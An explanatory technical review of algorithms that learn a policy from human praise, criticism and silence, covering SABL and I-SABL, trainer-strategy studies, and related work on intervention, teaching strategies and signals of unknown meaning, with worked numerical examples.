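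A single number for silence can't represent both approval and disapproval. *Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues) describes this problem for a learner that codes praise as +1, criticism as −1 and silence as 0. Zero is better than −1, which may mean the learner should repeat the action, but it is also worse than +1, which may mean it should try something else. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) presents SABL, which is designed to use the trainer's habits to work out what silence means.

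### The trainer model

SABL assumes that the trainer responds in two steps. They first judge whether the action matches the target policy, and misjudge it with probability ε. Then they decide whether to respond at all. After an action they think is right, they stay silent with probability μ+ and otherwise approve. After an action they think is wrong, they stay silent with probability μ− and otherwise disapprove. Multiplying the probabilities along each route gives the whole model:

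| Response | If the action is right | If the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | (1−ε)(1−μ+) | ε(1−μ+) |
| Disapproval | ε(1−μ−) | (1−ε)(1−μ−) |
| Silence | (1−ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1−ε)μ− |

The probability of silence has two terms because a trainer can stay silent for two reasons. After a correct action, the trainer may recognize that it is correct and not praise it, or mistake it for an error and not punish it.

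The two μ values describe the trainer's feedback strategy. A balanced trainer has low values for both and responds to nearly every action. A reward-focused trainer has a low μ+ and a high μ−, so they praise right actions and ignore wrong ones. A punishment-focused trainer has the opposite values, so they ignore right actions and punish wrong ones. An inactive trainer has high values for both and seldom responds. In the model, ε and both μ values are constant across situations and throughout the session, and the trainer's response depends only on the latest situation and action.

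### The algorithm

SABL keeps a row of probabilities for each situation and works as follows:

1. Set every entry to 1 divided by the number of actions (0.25 for the dog).
2. Observe the situation.
3. Take the action with the highest entry in that situation's row.
4. Wait until the run is over and read the last signal the trainer gave, or record silence if there was none.
5. For each action in the row, suppose that it is the right one, and multiply its entry by the probability of the trainer's response under that supposition. The action just taken gets the probability from the "right" column of the model, and every other action gets the one from the "wrong" column.
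6. Rescale the row so that it adds up to 1, and go back to step 2 unless the trainer has ended the session.

Suppose a reward-focused trainer has ε = 0.1, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9. The probability of silence is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after a right action and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 after a wrong one. A new rat appears, the dog runs left, and the trainer does nothing. The entry for "left" becomes 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.045, and each of the other three becomes 0.25 × 0.82 = 0.205. After rescaling, "left" falls from 25% to about 7%, and the others rise to 31% each. Silence from this trainer therefore lowers "left" almost as much as explicit disapproval, which would have taken it down to about 4%.

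Loftin and colleagues call the method Bayesian and define its output as the maximum-likelihood policy, the policy under which the observed feedback would have been most probable. The two descriptions are consistent because step 1 gives every action the same prior. Bayes' rule multiplies each policy's likelihood by its prior, and multiplying every likelihood by the same constant doesn't change which is highest, so the maximum-likelihood policy is also the most probable policy given the feedback.

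With an uneven prior, the most probable action can differ from the actions that the feedback alone favours. Suppose the dog starts out 90% sure that it should run left, and a trainer with ε = 0.1 disapproves once. "Left" now has weight 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, against about 0.03 for each alternative, so it is still the most probable action, although the feedback alone favours the other three. Uneven priors occur in practice. *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* describes a later system by Peng, Loftin and colleagues in which the trainer first types a command such as "move the red bag to the blue room", and a language model turns it into prior probabilities for the possible tasks.

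### How much a silence is worth

In SABL, explicit feedback provides the same evidence whatever the trainer's strategy. For approval, the factor 1−μ+ appears in both columns and cancels, so an approval favours "right" over "wrong" by (1−ε) to ε. A disapproval favours "wrong" by the same odds. A label provides the same evidence in Advise when C = 1−ε and each situation has exactly one right action, so the two trainer models differ only in how they treat silence.

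If μ+ and μ− are equal, both entries for silence reduce to that common value, and a silence changes nothing. In general, the probability of silence after a right action minus the probability after a wrong one is

(1−2ε)(μ+ − μ−)

If a trainer judges correctly more often than not, silence is evidence that the action was right when μ+ is larger than μ−, and that it was wrong when μ− is larger. The strategy labels are only a rough guide to this. A trainer who scolds every run they judge wrong but forgets to praise 30% of those they judge right (μ+ = 0.3, μ− = 0) is labelled balanced, because they usually respond in both cases. If they misjudge 10% of runs (ε = 0.1), they are silent after 27% of right runs and 3% of wrong ones. Silence is then nine times as likely after a right run as after a wrong one, which makes it as strong a sign of a right run as praise.

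Information theory gives a way to measure what the learner gains. One bit is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the probability of "yes" is p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

Suppose an action is as likely to be right as wrong, and the trainer is the reward-focused one above.

| Response | How often it occurs | Probability of "right" afterwards | Uncertainty left (bits) | Average gain (bits) |
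|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Disapproval | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Silence | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

The last column is how often a response occurs multiplied by the uncertainty it removes. The total is about 0.43 bits per action, and silence supplies about 0.16 of them, a little over a third. A learner that skips silences gets 0.27 bits, so it needs roughly 1.6 times as many actions to learn the same amount. This figure is approximate because the gain from each response depends on what the learner has already learned. On the dog's first run at a new rat, where each direction has one chance in four, a response carries 0.34 bits and silence supplies 0.11 of them, also about a third.

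If a trainer never errs, praises every right run and stays silent after every wrong one, a dog that rules out a direction after each silence finds the right one of four in 2.5 runs on average. A dog that ignores silence and picks at random until it earns praise takes four runs on average. Over twelve rats, the expected totals are 30 and 48 runs.

Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers to measure how much a learner gains by interpreting silence. The task was sequential and took place on a 15 × 15 grid, where the learner had to identify which of 48 squares was the goal and which of two kinds of obstacle to avoid. The error rate was 0.05, and the μ values were 0.1 and 0.9. With a reward-focused trainer, SABL identified the right policy after an average of 65 steps when it interpreted silence correctly and 153 when it ignored silence. With a punishment-focused trainer, the averages were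 51 and 191 steps, and SABL needed 11 explicit signals when it interpreted silence correctly, compared with 37 when it ignored silence.

 

These savings are larger than the factor of about 1.6 that an even split between right and wrong actions would give for these trainers too. One reason is that more of the learner's actions are right as it improves, and this punishment-focused trainer gives explicit feedback after only 14% of right actions, so almost all the information comes from silence. The simulated trainers also followed exactly the model that SABL assumes, which no person does.

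Loftin and colleagues point out that scoring silence above zero for a punishment-focused trainer can still lead a numerical learner to abandon a correct action. Suppose silence counts as +0.5, and the dog has earned one praise for running left, the correct direction. The trainer then stays silent, and nine silences pull the average for "left" down from 1 to 0.55. If the trainer once praised "up" by mistake, the average for "up" is still 1, so the dog switches to it. In SABL, each of those silences makes "left" more probable.

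### How people use silence

To find out which strategies people follow, Loftin and colleagues calculated the shares of right and wrong actions that got no explicit feedback in each session. They used these shares to estimate μ+ and μ−, and set one half as the boundary between low and high. The table shows the results for volunteers who trained the dog in two online studies, and for paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who trained a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

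| Strategy | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | 3 | 10 |

These are counts of sessions, although the 2014 paper labels the volunteers' figures as participants. Roughly 100 volunteers produced the 227 sessions, so the figures count some people's habits several times.

More than half of the volunteers' sessions were reward-focused, compared with only 11% of the paid workers'. Recruitment explains at least part of the gap. Loftin and colleagues sought volunteers in a university class, on a departmental mailing list and in two online dog-training communities, one of them devoted to positive reinforcement. In the first study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to use a reward-focused strategy, a statistically significant relationship. Only four participants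 in the second study had no such experience, so it could hardly test this relationship.

The paid workers had a different incentive. They earned 25 cents, plus a bonus if the learner reached 90% accuracy, so they had a reason to give as much feedback as possible. Loftin and colleagues left out sessions in which the learner stayed below 50% accuracy, to exclude people who had made no effort. This may have removed some sincere trainers who gave little feedback, because some of the learners learned nothing from silence and would have improved slowly with such trainers.

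The learner's appearance made no significant difference. In later Mechanical Turk studies, the dog cried out when punished, and 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% for a silent dog. Loftin and colleagues conclude that such details of the task influence people's strategies, but their tests found no significant difference between these conditions.

Most people kept to one strategy. Loftin and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each session in the first volunteer study and found no change of strategy in 85% of sessions. The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced, in 10 of 144 sessions, perhaps because trainers began to single out the few remaining mistakes once the dog mostly behaved well. One participant described praising right runs only now and then as the dog improved, while still ignoring wrong ones. This change would badly mislead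 a learner that kept μ+ at 0.1. With the reward-focused values above, two silences outweigh one praise, so a dog praised once for running left would give up on "left" after two unrewarded runs.

### Silence in longer tasks

The habits people show with the rats don't carry over to every task. Peng and colleagues had 30 Mechanical Turk workers train a virtual dog to follow commands in a small house, where it had to walk through several rooms and sometimes push a chair or a bag. Of 307 training sessions, 249 followed an inactive strategy, 42 followed a punishment-focused one, and only 16 followed either of the two strategies that had dominated with the rats. The dog often took the right steps without any feedback, and Peng and colleagues think this led people to ignore good behaviour. The dog still learned 90% of the tasks. When people trained the same task more than once, their explicit feedback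 usually declined, mostly after the dog had reached the goal.

In robotics, a person often has a stronger way to respond, which is to take over the controls. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat the decision not to take over as evidence, much as SABL treats silence. In their model, the probability that the person takes over is

Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

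Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. Suppose the robot's expected action is worse than the person's by 1. If c = 0, the person leaves the robot alone with probability 0.16, compared with 0.50 if the two actions are equally good, so a good robot is about three times as likely to be left alone as a bad one. If c = 2, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.98, so being left alone is very weak evidence that the robot's action is good. SABL has no term for effort, but a trainer who finds pressing the buttons tiresome would have high values of both μ+ and μ−.

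Korkmaz and Bıyık also assume that people decide before they see the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what they expect the robot to do. In four simulated tasks, their method matched or beat every alternative they tried. As in the grid experiment, the simulated people followed the same model the learner used.

Real people may respond to how a task has been progressing rather than to single actions. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in three tasks, about 200,000 time steps in all. It estimated how good each robot action was compared with the best one available, and found almost the same values when people took over as when they didn't. People took over when the robot's prospects had levelled off or worsened over the preceding stretch of time.

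Eight people is a small sample, and taking over a robot arm differs from pressing a "bad" button. But if trainers behave like this, silence in a sequential task mainly shows that the agent has been doing well enough recently, and SABL would wrongly attribute the silence to the latest action. The dog's task largely avoids this problem because in each run the dog either chases off the rat or fails.

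### Mistakes in explicit feedback

People's explicit signals were fairly accurate. Loftin and colleagues put the average error rate at 0.085 for the volunteers and 0.034 for the paid workers who trained a dog or a robot. One participant reported "hitting the wrong buttons" at first.

ε could be estimated only from explicit feedback, because a silence doesn't reveal what the trainer thought of the action. For reward-focused trainers, this can distort the estimate. The earlier trainer with a true ε of 0.1, for example, rarely scolds, so when the dog runs the wrong way, half of the trainer's few explicit signals are mistaken praise. If the dog is right a quarter of the time, 21% of all the trainer's explicit signals are wrong. If it is right 90% of the time, only 2% are. The share of explicit signals that are wrong therefore depends on the dog's progress as well as the trainer's accuracy. When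 μ+ = μ−, the dog's progress doesn't affect the share, so the figure for the paid workers, who were mostly balanced, is probably the more reliable of the two.

### SABL against two numerical learners

The first volunteer study compared SABL with M−0 and M+0, two learners that treat feedback as reward. Both of these learners score approval as +1 and disapproval as −1, keep a table of the average score for each action in each situation, and take the action with the highest average. Untried actions have a score of zero. M−0, modelled on TAMER, ignores runs without feedback, while M+0, modelled on COBOT, counts them as zeros.

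Of the 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog and 51 finished at least two. Each new dog used a different algorithm. The dog learned the right response to all twelve rats in 53% of SABL sessions, 17% of M−0 sessions and 19% of M+0 sessions. SABL also took significantly fewer runs to get 75% of the policy right and to get all of it right, and its trainers ended their sessions sooner.

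The differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance, even though the statistical tests treated sessions by the same person as independent. They are weaker evidence about TAMER and COBOT themselves. Knox and Stone built TAMER to generalise from one situation to similar ones, which M−0's table cannot do. SABL's table can't either, so the comparison was fair in this respect, but a full version of TAMER with access to the rats' positions might have learned from one rat on the left edge what to do about the other two.

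The result also doesn't support interpreting silence as feedback. Loftin and colleagues ran SABL with μ+ = μ− = 0.1 in this study, and with equal values SABL ignores silence, just as M−0 does. Under these settings, SABL's choices also didn't depend on the assumed error rate, because for any ε below one half, the best action is the one with the highest number of approvals minus disapprovals.

The study therefore compared a learner that picks the action with the highest net count with learners that pick the action with the highest average. The difference would seldom matter if trainers gave exactly one signal per run, because an action's average is positive exactly when its net count is. But people could press the buttons several times during a run, and SABL kept only the last signal, whereas M−0 and M+0 added them all.

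Counting every press separately can keep the dog from returning to a correct action. Suppose the dog correctly runs left and a confused trainer presses "bad" three times. M−0 then scores "left" at −3. The dog tries the other three directions and gets one "bad" for each, so they average −1 and stay there after further single presses. The dog will not try "left" again unless the trainer starts pressing "bad" more times per action. SABL counts the three presses as one disapproval, so the dog tries "left" again once the other directions have collected two disapprovals each.

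Late signals are also a problem for M−0. If a "good" meant for the previous run arrives at the start of the next one, and the trainer then presses "bad" for the new run, M−0 adds the two and gets zero, while SABL keeps the "bad". So the handling of repeated signals could account for much of SABL's lead. A version of M−0 that kept only the last signal would have tested this, but the study did not include one.

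## Inferring the trainer's habits during training

SABL needs values for μ+ and μ− before training starts, but a designer seldom knows who the trainer will be. Setting the two values equal is safe, but it makes the learner ignore silence. Loftin and colleagues therefore developed a second algorithm, I-SABL (inferring SABL), which estimates both values from the same feedback it uses to learn the policy.

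Working out whether a trainer tends to stay silent after right actions or after wrong ones requires evidence about which actions were right, which is also what the learner is trying to learn. Explicit feedback provides this evidence, because approval favours "right" and disapproval favours "wrong" under every strategy. A few praised or scolded runs show which direction is probably right for some of the rats. The learner can then check whether the silences for those rats followed right runs or wrong ones, and use the answer to interpret silences for the other rats.

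### Alternating between policy and strategy

I-SABL looks for the policy λ that makes the whole training history h most probable, averaged over all strategies:

best policy = the λ that maximises ∫∫ p(h | μ+, μ−, λ) dμ+ dμ−

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, so every pair of μ values counts equally at the start.

SABL could keep a separate table for each rat because, with the strategy fixed, feedback about one rat reveals nothing about the others. An unknown strategy links them. Feedback about one rat changes which strategy is probable, and this changes the meaning of silence for all twelve. An exact search would have to compare all 16.8 million policies. I-SABL avoids this with expectation maximisation, the procedure Yamagata and colleagues used to estimate C. Here the strategy is the hidden fact and the policy is what the program re-estimates. After every run, the program does the following:

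1. It picks a policy at random as a first guess.
2. It supposes that this policy is the target and calculates, for each pair of μ values, how probable the history would be. Pairs that fit the history well get a large weight.
3. It uses these weights to calculate how much evidence a silence provides on average, and chooses the best-supported action for each situation.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new policy until the policy stops changing.

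Step 3 comes down to a simple score for each action in each situation:

score = α × (approvals − disapprovals) + β × silences

The counts cover only the runs in which the learner took that action in that situation. The two weights are

α = ln[(1−ε)/ε] × ∫∫ p(h | μ+, μ−, λ) dμ+ dμ−

β = ∫∫ p(h | μ+, μ−, λ) × ln{[(1−ε)μ+ + εμ−] / [εμ+ + (1−ε)μ−]} dμ+ dμ−

The fraction inside β is the probability of silence after a right action divided by its probability after a wrong one. Its logarithm is positive when silence is evidence that the action was right and negative when it is evidence that the action was wrong.

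Dividing α and β by the integral in α makes both easier to interpret without changing the ranking of the actions. α becomes ln[(1−ε)/ε], the weight of one explicit signal, which is 2.20 when ε is 0.1. β becomes the average weight of one silence, with the strategies that best fit the history counting most. For any ε below one half, β lies between −α and α, so a silence never counts for more than an explicit signal. When β is zero, the score depends only on the net count of approvals, and I-SABL chooses the same actions as SABL with equal μ values.

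### A history of five runs

Suppose the dog has met two rats, A and B, and ε is 0.1. For rat A, it ran up and then right, getting no response either time, and then ran left twice, getting approval both times. For rat B, it ran up once and got no response. To keep the sums short, this example allows only three strategies: balanced (μ+ = μ− = 0.1), reward-focused (μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9) and punishment-focused (μ+ = 0.9, μ− = 0.1).

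Let the random first guess be that "up" is right for both rats. Step 2 then gives these figures:

| Strategy | Probability of the history (millionths) | Share of the weight | Weight of one silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 8 | 3% | 0 |
| Reward-focused | 215 | 91% | −1.52 |
| Punishment-focused | 12 | 5% | +1.52 |

The reward-focused strategy is already much more likely than the others, even though the guess about rat A is poor. A balanced trainer would rarely stay silent three times in five runs, and a punishment-focused trainer would rarely press "good" twice. The average weight of a silence is −1.31.

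In step 3, "left" scores 2 × 2.20 = 4.39 for rat A, "down" scores 0, and "up" and "right" score −1.31 each. For rat B, "up" scores −1.31 and the three untried directions score 0. The new policy is therefore "left" for rat A and anything except "up" for rat B. A second round raises the share of the reward-focused strategy to 99.8% and moves the weight of a silence to −1.51. The policy doesn't change, so the program stops.

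The trainer has never given explicit feedback about rat B, but the dog now has a reason to try a different direction. SABL with equal μ values would have rated all four directions equally.

The size of the effect depends on which strategies the learner considers. With the three above, a history like this is 4.5 times as probable if "up" is wrong for rat B as if it is right. The ratio is only 2.2 when μ+ and μ− can take any value between 0 and 1, as in the version of I-SABL that trained with people, because many of the additional strategies are close to balanced and silence provides little information under those strategies.

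### When explicit feedback is too scarce

Suppose that the dog has met each of the twelve rats once and the trainer has never responded. Perhaps all twelve runs were right and the trainer is punishment-focused, or perhaps all twelve were wrong and the trainer is reward-focused. With the values above, each silence has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in both cases.

The tie doesn't depend on these values. Swapping μ+ and μ− turns the formula for silence after a right action into the formula for silence after a wrong one. I-SABL gives every pair of values the same initial weight, so for each pair that fits "all right", the swapped pair fits "all wrong" equally well. More silences for the same twelve runs therefore can't distinguish "all right" from "all wrong".

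Expectation maximisation then settles on whichever explanation is closer to its random starting policy. If that policy agrees with more than half of the twelve runs, β is positive and the next policy treats all twelve as right; if it agrees with fewer, β is negative and the next policy treats them all as wrong. With four directions, a random policy agrees with about a quarter of the runs, so the program will nearly always interpret silence as "wrong" and send the dog somewhere new.

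That is a sensible decision, since a dog that runs at random is wrong three times out of four, but the likelihood doesn't favour it. All twelve runs are right under one policy and all are wrong under 3¹², or 531,441, policies. A learner that calculated the total probability of "all wrong" would add up the probabilities of all those policies. I-SABL looks only for the single best policy, so the two explanations tie. Trying several directions for the same rat also helps to distinguish them, because the directions cannot all be right. In a task with only two actions, neither argument applies and the two explanations tie exactly.

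A single approval may not be enough to resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the dog runs left ten times for the same rat and gets one approval and nine silences. If left is correct and the trainer is punishment-focused, the approval was rare praise, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If left is wrong and the trainer is reward-focused, the approval was a mistake, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The nine silences are equally probable in both cases, so the learner still can't tell whether left is correct. With a known strategy, the same approval would have favoured left being correct by nine to one.

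A scolding for a different direction would help much more, because a punishment-focused trainer scolds a wrong run with probability 0.81 and a reward-focused one with probability 0.09. I-SABL therefore needs some contrast between runs, and a trainer who hardly ever presses a button provides little.

### I-SABL with people

In their second volunteer study, Loftin and colleagues compared I-SABL with SABL on the task with the rats. SABL again assumed a balanced trainer and so ignored silence. Forty-three people took part, and 26 finished training at least one dog. The dog learned the right response to all twelve rats in 50% of I-SABL sessions and 23% of SABL sessions, a statistically significant difference.

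I-SABL also needed significantly fewer runs to get the whole policy right, and its trainers ended their sessions sooner. The two algorithms were about equally fast at getting half or three quarters of the policy right. This fits how I-SABL works. It can use silence only after explicit feedback has revealed something about the trainer, and by then the dog has learned the right direction for several rats.

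This is better evidence for interpreting silence than the first study was, because the two algorithms treat explicit feedback identically, including repeated button presses, and differ mainly in β.

The participants suited I-SABL well, though. Of the 83 sessions whose strategies Loftin and colleagues tabulated, 62 began as reward-focused, compared with 64 of 144 in the first study. According to their 2014 paper, the participants came only from dog-training forums, while their 2015 paper lists the same recruiting sources as before in different proportions, but either way most had experience with dogs. I-SABL should have much less of an advantage with balanced trainers, who leave few runs without a response. The 83 sessions also came from a small number of people, so the result is probably less certain than the tests suggest.

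This study did not test M−0 or M+0, the two numerical learners. Combining its results with those of the first study does not show that I-SABL beats M−0, because SABL fell from 53% fully correct sessions in the first study to 23% in this one. I-SABL's 50% is no higher than SABL's original figure. Loftin and colleagues attribute SABL's decline to the larger share of reward-focused trainers. They expect that M−0 and M+0 would also have done worse, but acknowledge that they cannot compare either one with I-SABL.

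Loftin and colleagues could have compared SABL and I-SABL with more participants. In the eight Mechanical Turk studies, which had 594 participants in total, the software picked one of the two algorithms at random for each dog. But they used those sessions to study people's strategies, and based their comparison of the algorithms on the volunteers.

They also ran simulations with between 2 and 20 situations, up to four actions and an error rate of 0.2. The simulated trainers' μ values ranged from balanced to very lopsided. I-SABL did about as well as SABL when μ+ and μ− were equal, and its lead grew as they moved apart. The learners acted at random while estimating the best policy, so the results show how fast the estimate improves but leave out any effect of a learner's choices on its feedback.

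### A sequential task with 192 candidates

A simple count for each direction works for the rats because each run is independent of the others. A sequential task usually has too many situations for that. The 15 × 15 grid world from the earlier simulations has 225 squares, and four possible moves on each would give about 10¹³⁵ deterministic policies. Most of these would make the agent wander pointlessly, which no trainer would want.

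Loftin and colleagues shortened the list by considering only policies that are optimal for some combination of a goal and obstacles to avoid. With 48 possible goals and four sets of obstacles to avoid (neither kind, either one or both), there are 192 tasks. They described each task with a reward function that gives 1 at the goal, −100 on a forbidden obstacle and 0 elsewhere, then solved all 192 in advance to get one candidate policy per task. The rewards were used only to compute these policies, and the learner never received them.

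A "right" action is now one that is optimal for the trainer's task. If the learner steps north and the trainer approves, every candidate task in which north is a good move from that square becomes more probable. Each of these tasks also determines which moves are good on every other square, so a few signals can determine behaviour in places the learner has never visited.

I-SABL doesn't need expectation maximisation with so few candidates. The program keeps a probability for each of the 576 combinations of a policy and one of the three strategies in the example above. After each step, it multiplies each combination's probability by the probability of the trainer's response given that combination, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

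The table shows the average number of steps before the correct policy became the most probable one, with the number of explicit signals in brackets. The error rate was 0.05.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44.4 (39.1) | 46.7 (40.5) | 67.3 (60.0) | 65.6 (58.1) |
| Reward-focused | 68.7 (54.1) | 152.8 (71.4) | 65.0 (50.8) | Failed in most runs |
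| Punishment-focused | 76.2 (14.8) | 190.9 (37.4) | Failed in most runs | 51.3 (11.1) |

With both the reward-focused and the punishment-focused trainer, I-SABL took less than half as many steps as the version of SABL that ignores silence. Not knowing the trainer's strategy at the start barely slowed I-SABL with the reward-focused trainer. It may have slowed it more with the punishment-focused one, where I-SABL needed 76 steps (±25) and a correctly informed SABL needed 51 (±18), but the margins of error are too wide to be sure. The punishment-focused trainer had to send about 15 explicit signals to I-SABL, compared with 37 to the SABL that assumed a balanced trainer.

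Learners that assumed the opposite of the trainer's strategy did far worse than learners that ignored silence. For example, a reward-focused trainer is silent after 86% of wrong steps, but a learner that assumes the trainer is punishment-focused expects silence after 86% of right steps and only 14% of wrong ones. Each silence after a wrong step therefore multiplies the learner's odds that the step was right by about six. This encourages the learner to continue in the same direction, where it will meet more silence. Praise would correct it, but this trainer seldom praises wrong steps, and the learner is taking few right ones. I-SABL avoids this problem as long as it gets enough explicit feedback to recognise the trainer's strategy.

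To use a short list of candidate tasks, the designer must know how actions change the situation in order to solve each task beforehand, and must have thought of the task the trainer wants. If the goal is on a 49th square, the learner can only become confident in one of the 48 wrong candidates. The method also assumes that the trainer judges steps by whether they are optimal, so it treats a trainer who scolds an efficient route for looking clumsy as making mistakes. The list grows quickly, since a third kind of obstacle would double it. Loftin and colleagues leave it to future work to handle tasks where the designer can't list every candidate.

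*Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (2019) relaxes the requirement to know the environment. Its algorithm, behaviour-aware modelling, learns from the trainer's demonstrations and feedback and from the changes of situation it observes. It assumes that demonstrations and feedback both depend on how valuable the trainer thinks each action is, and it interprets the feedback with a modified version of SABL.

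### Habits outside the list

The grid-world learner considered only three strategies. Loftin and colleagues left out the inactive strategy because it was rare with the rats, but it dominated when Peng and colleagues had people train a dog in a house. A learner limited to the other three has to attribute long silences to a reward-focused or punishment-focused trainer, so it treats them as feedback even when they mean nothing. Adding the inactive strategy would be easy, although the learner could infer little from such a trainer's silences.

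Habits that change during training are harder for I-SABL to handle, because it assumes constant μ values and weights old and new feedback equally. In the house, 26 of the 30 participants changed strategy at least once, within a task or between tasks. Among tasks that people trained more than once, 71% of the changes were from a reward-focused or punishment-focused strategy to an inactive one. Peng and colleagues suggest that trainers grow tired of giving feedback, or stop teaching and watch to see whether the dog has learned.

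When a trainer stops giving feedback, the effect depends on their original habit. A punishment-focused trainer who falls silent once the dog behaves well does no harm, because I-SABL will interpret the silence as approval. In 90% of the changes from punishment-focused to inactive, the dog had already learned the task. A reward-focused trainer who stops praising a dog that has learned the task leads I-SABL to a wrong inference, as they would SABL.

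Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, also assume constant habits, but suggest that a forgetting factor, which gradually reduces the weight of old evidence, could handle changes. Their method applies the grid world's joint calculation to teaching by example. Write θ for what the person wants to teach, φ for the person's teaching strategy, and u for what the person does in situation x. The robot updates a joint belief b:

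new b(θ, φ) ∝ old b(θ, φ) × P(u | x, θ, φ)

In one example, a robot has to learn which screws count as short, and the person points at one short screw in each round. Some people point at a short screw at random, while others choose one near the boundary between short and long. Suppose a person points at a 5 cm screw. If they choose screws near the boundary, the boundary is close to 5 cm, but if they choose at random, it could be anywhere above that. If they point at a 2 cm screw in the next round, they are probably choosing at random, and the robot should reconsider what it concluded from the first screw.

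Losey and O'Malley compared this with a robot that averages over both strategies but never updates their probabilities. After one round the two robots did equally well, because nothing had yet revealed the person's strategy. With more rounds, the robot with the joint belief approached the performance of one given the strategy from the start, even when 90% of the simulated people chose screws near the boundary and the robot initially gave both strategies equal probability.

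They also tested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Simulated people showed the robot how to move around an 8 × 8 grid. A number φ between −1 and +1 described whether they favoured squares with low or high immediate reward more than an optimal demonstrator would. In every setting tested, the joint learner lost significantly less reward than robots that assumed φ = −1 or φ = +1 for everyone. The advantage held when the demonstrations contained noise missing from the learner's model, although its estimates of φ got worse.

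But −1 and +1 are the two extremes, and the simulated people were spread evenly between them. Earlier work usually assumed φ = 0, the midpoint, and Losey and O'Malley did not test a robot that made this assumption. Their results show that inferring the strategy is better than a badly wrong guess, but not how much it improves on a reasonable one. No real person took part in the experiments.

### Signals of unknown meaning

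I-SABL has to infer the meaning of only one response, silence. It can do this because the designer has already fixed what the "good" and "bad" buttons mean. People who speak to a robot, however, may use words the designer never listed.

In *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models*, Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer (2011) had a simulated learner infer the task, the teacher's way of giving feedback and the meaning of new words together. Lopes's slides *Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describe a test of this kind, in which a robot had to find out which object to pick up and where to take it. The teacher used eight words that the robot knew and eight that it didn't, and might use them to judge the robot's last action or to name the action it should take. The known words help the robot narrow down the task and the teacher's habits. If it is then fairly sure that the task requires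 it to grasp a certain object and that this teacher names actions, an unknown word probably means "grasp". The robot also chose informative actions, which shortened training.

Later work removed the known words. Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions*, used spoken words whose meanings were all unknown at the start. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, extended the approach to noisy signals with many measurements, including brain activity. Their learner has a list of possible tasks and knows that each signal means either "correct" or "incorrect", but not which. It tests each task as follows:

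1. It supposes that this is the task the person wants. Every past action was then either correct or incorrect, so every past signal gets a label.
2. It fits a classifier to the labelled signals, describing the "correct" and the "incorrect" ones by a bell-shaped distribution each.
3. It leaves out each signal in turn and checks how well a classifier trained on the others predicts its label.

When signals are labelled according to the true task, those with the same label tend to resemble each other, and the classifier predicts well. Labelling them according to a wrong task mislabels some of them, so the two groups overlap.

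This can fail in the same way as I-SABL does when it receives only silences. Grizou and colleagues give the example of a robot on a T-shaped track whose user wants it to go to either the left or the right end of the crossbar. If the robot moves only along the bar, the signals form two neat groups under either task, with opposite meanings, so both tasks fit equally well. Moving up and down the stem reveals what the signals mean, but not the task, because up is correct for both tasks and down is incorrect for both. The robot can then identify the task by moving along the bar.

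In a larger environment, there may be no place where all the candidate tasks agree. The learner therefore plans its movements towards places where it would expect different signals for different tasks, allowing for uncertainty about both the task and the signals' meanings. In a simulated 5 × 5 grid with 25 possible goals, this planning identified the first goal faster than random movement did, while always pursuing the most probable goal rarely worked.

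The brain signals were error-related potentials, patterns that electrodes on the scalp can pick up after a person sees a machine make a mistake. Using them normally requires a calibration session of 30 to 40 minutes, in which the person watches actions already known to be right or wrong. Grizou and colleagues compared their method with learners that first spent 200, 300 or 400 steps on calibration. Their method always identified the first goal correctly, while the calibrated learners did so between 23% and 76% of the time, depending on signal quality and calibration length. With the cleanest signals, the new method completed about 20 tasks in 500 steps. In one run with signals of 80% accuracy, it found its first goal by step 85, when a 400-step calibration would have been about a fifth complete.

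Part of this advantage comes from continued learning, since the calibrated learners never updated their classifiers once the task began. The signals were also recorded in an earlier experiment, in which people watched a device move towards or away from a target, so the signals couldn't change in response to the learner. Grizou and colleagues point out that live signals might, because brain responses vary with how often the machine makes mistakes, and people may alter their signals if they think a robot has misunderstood them. An earlier version of the method had already been run with live users.

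Since 2021, researchers have studied a more general form of this problem, called interaction-grounded learning. The learner never sees a reward, only feedback that depends on a hidden reward in some unknown way. According to *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024), the original version is solvable if the situation and action affect the feedback only through the hidden reward. SABL similarly assumes that trainers respond to a wrong run in the same way whichever rat it concerns.

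The assumption fails when different people express the same satisfaction differently, as users of a recommendation system do. The 2024 work therefore lets the feedback depend on the situation, which can include who the user is. The learner first acts at random and uses the results to estimate the hidden reward. This estimate is deliberately too low for policies in general but close to correct for the best one, so maximising it won't lead the learner to choose a poor policy.

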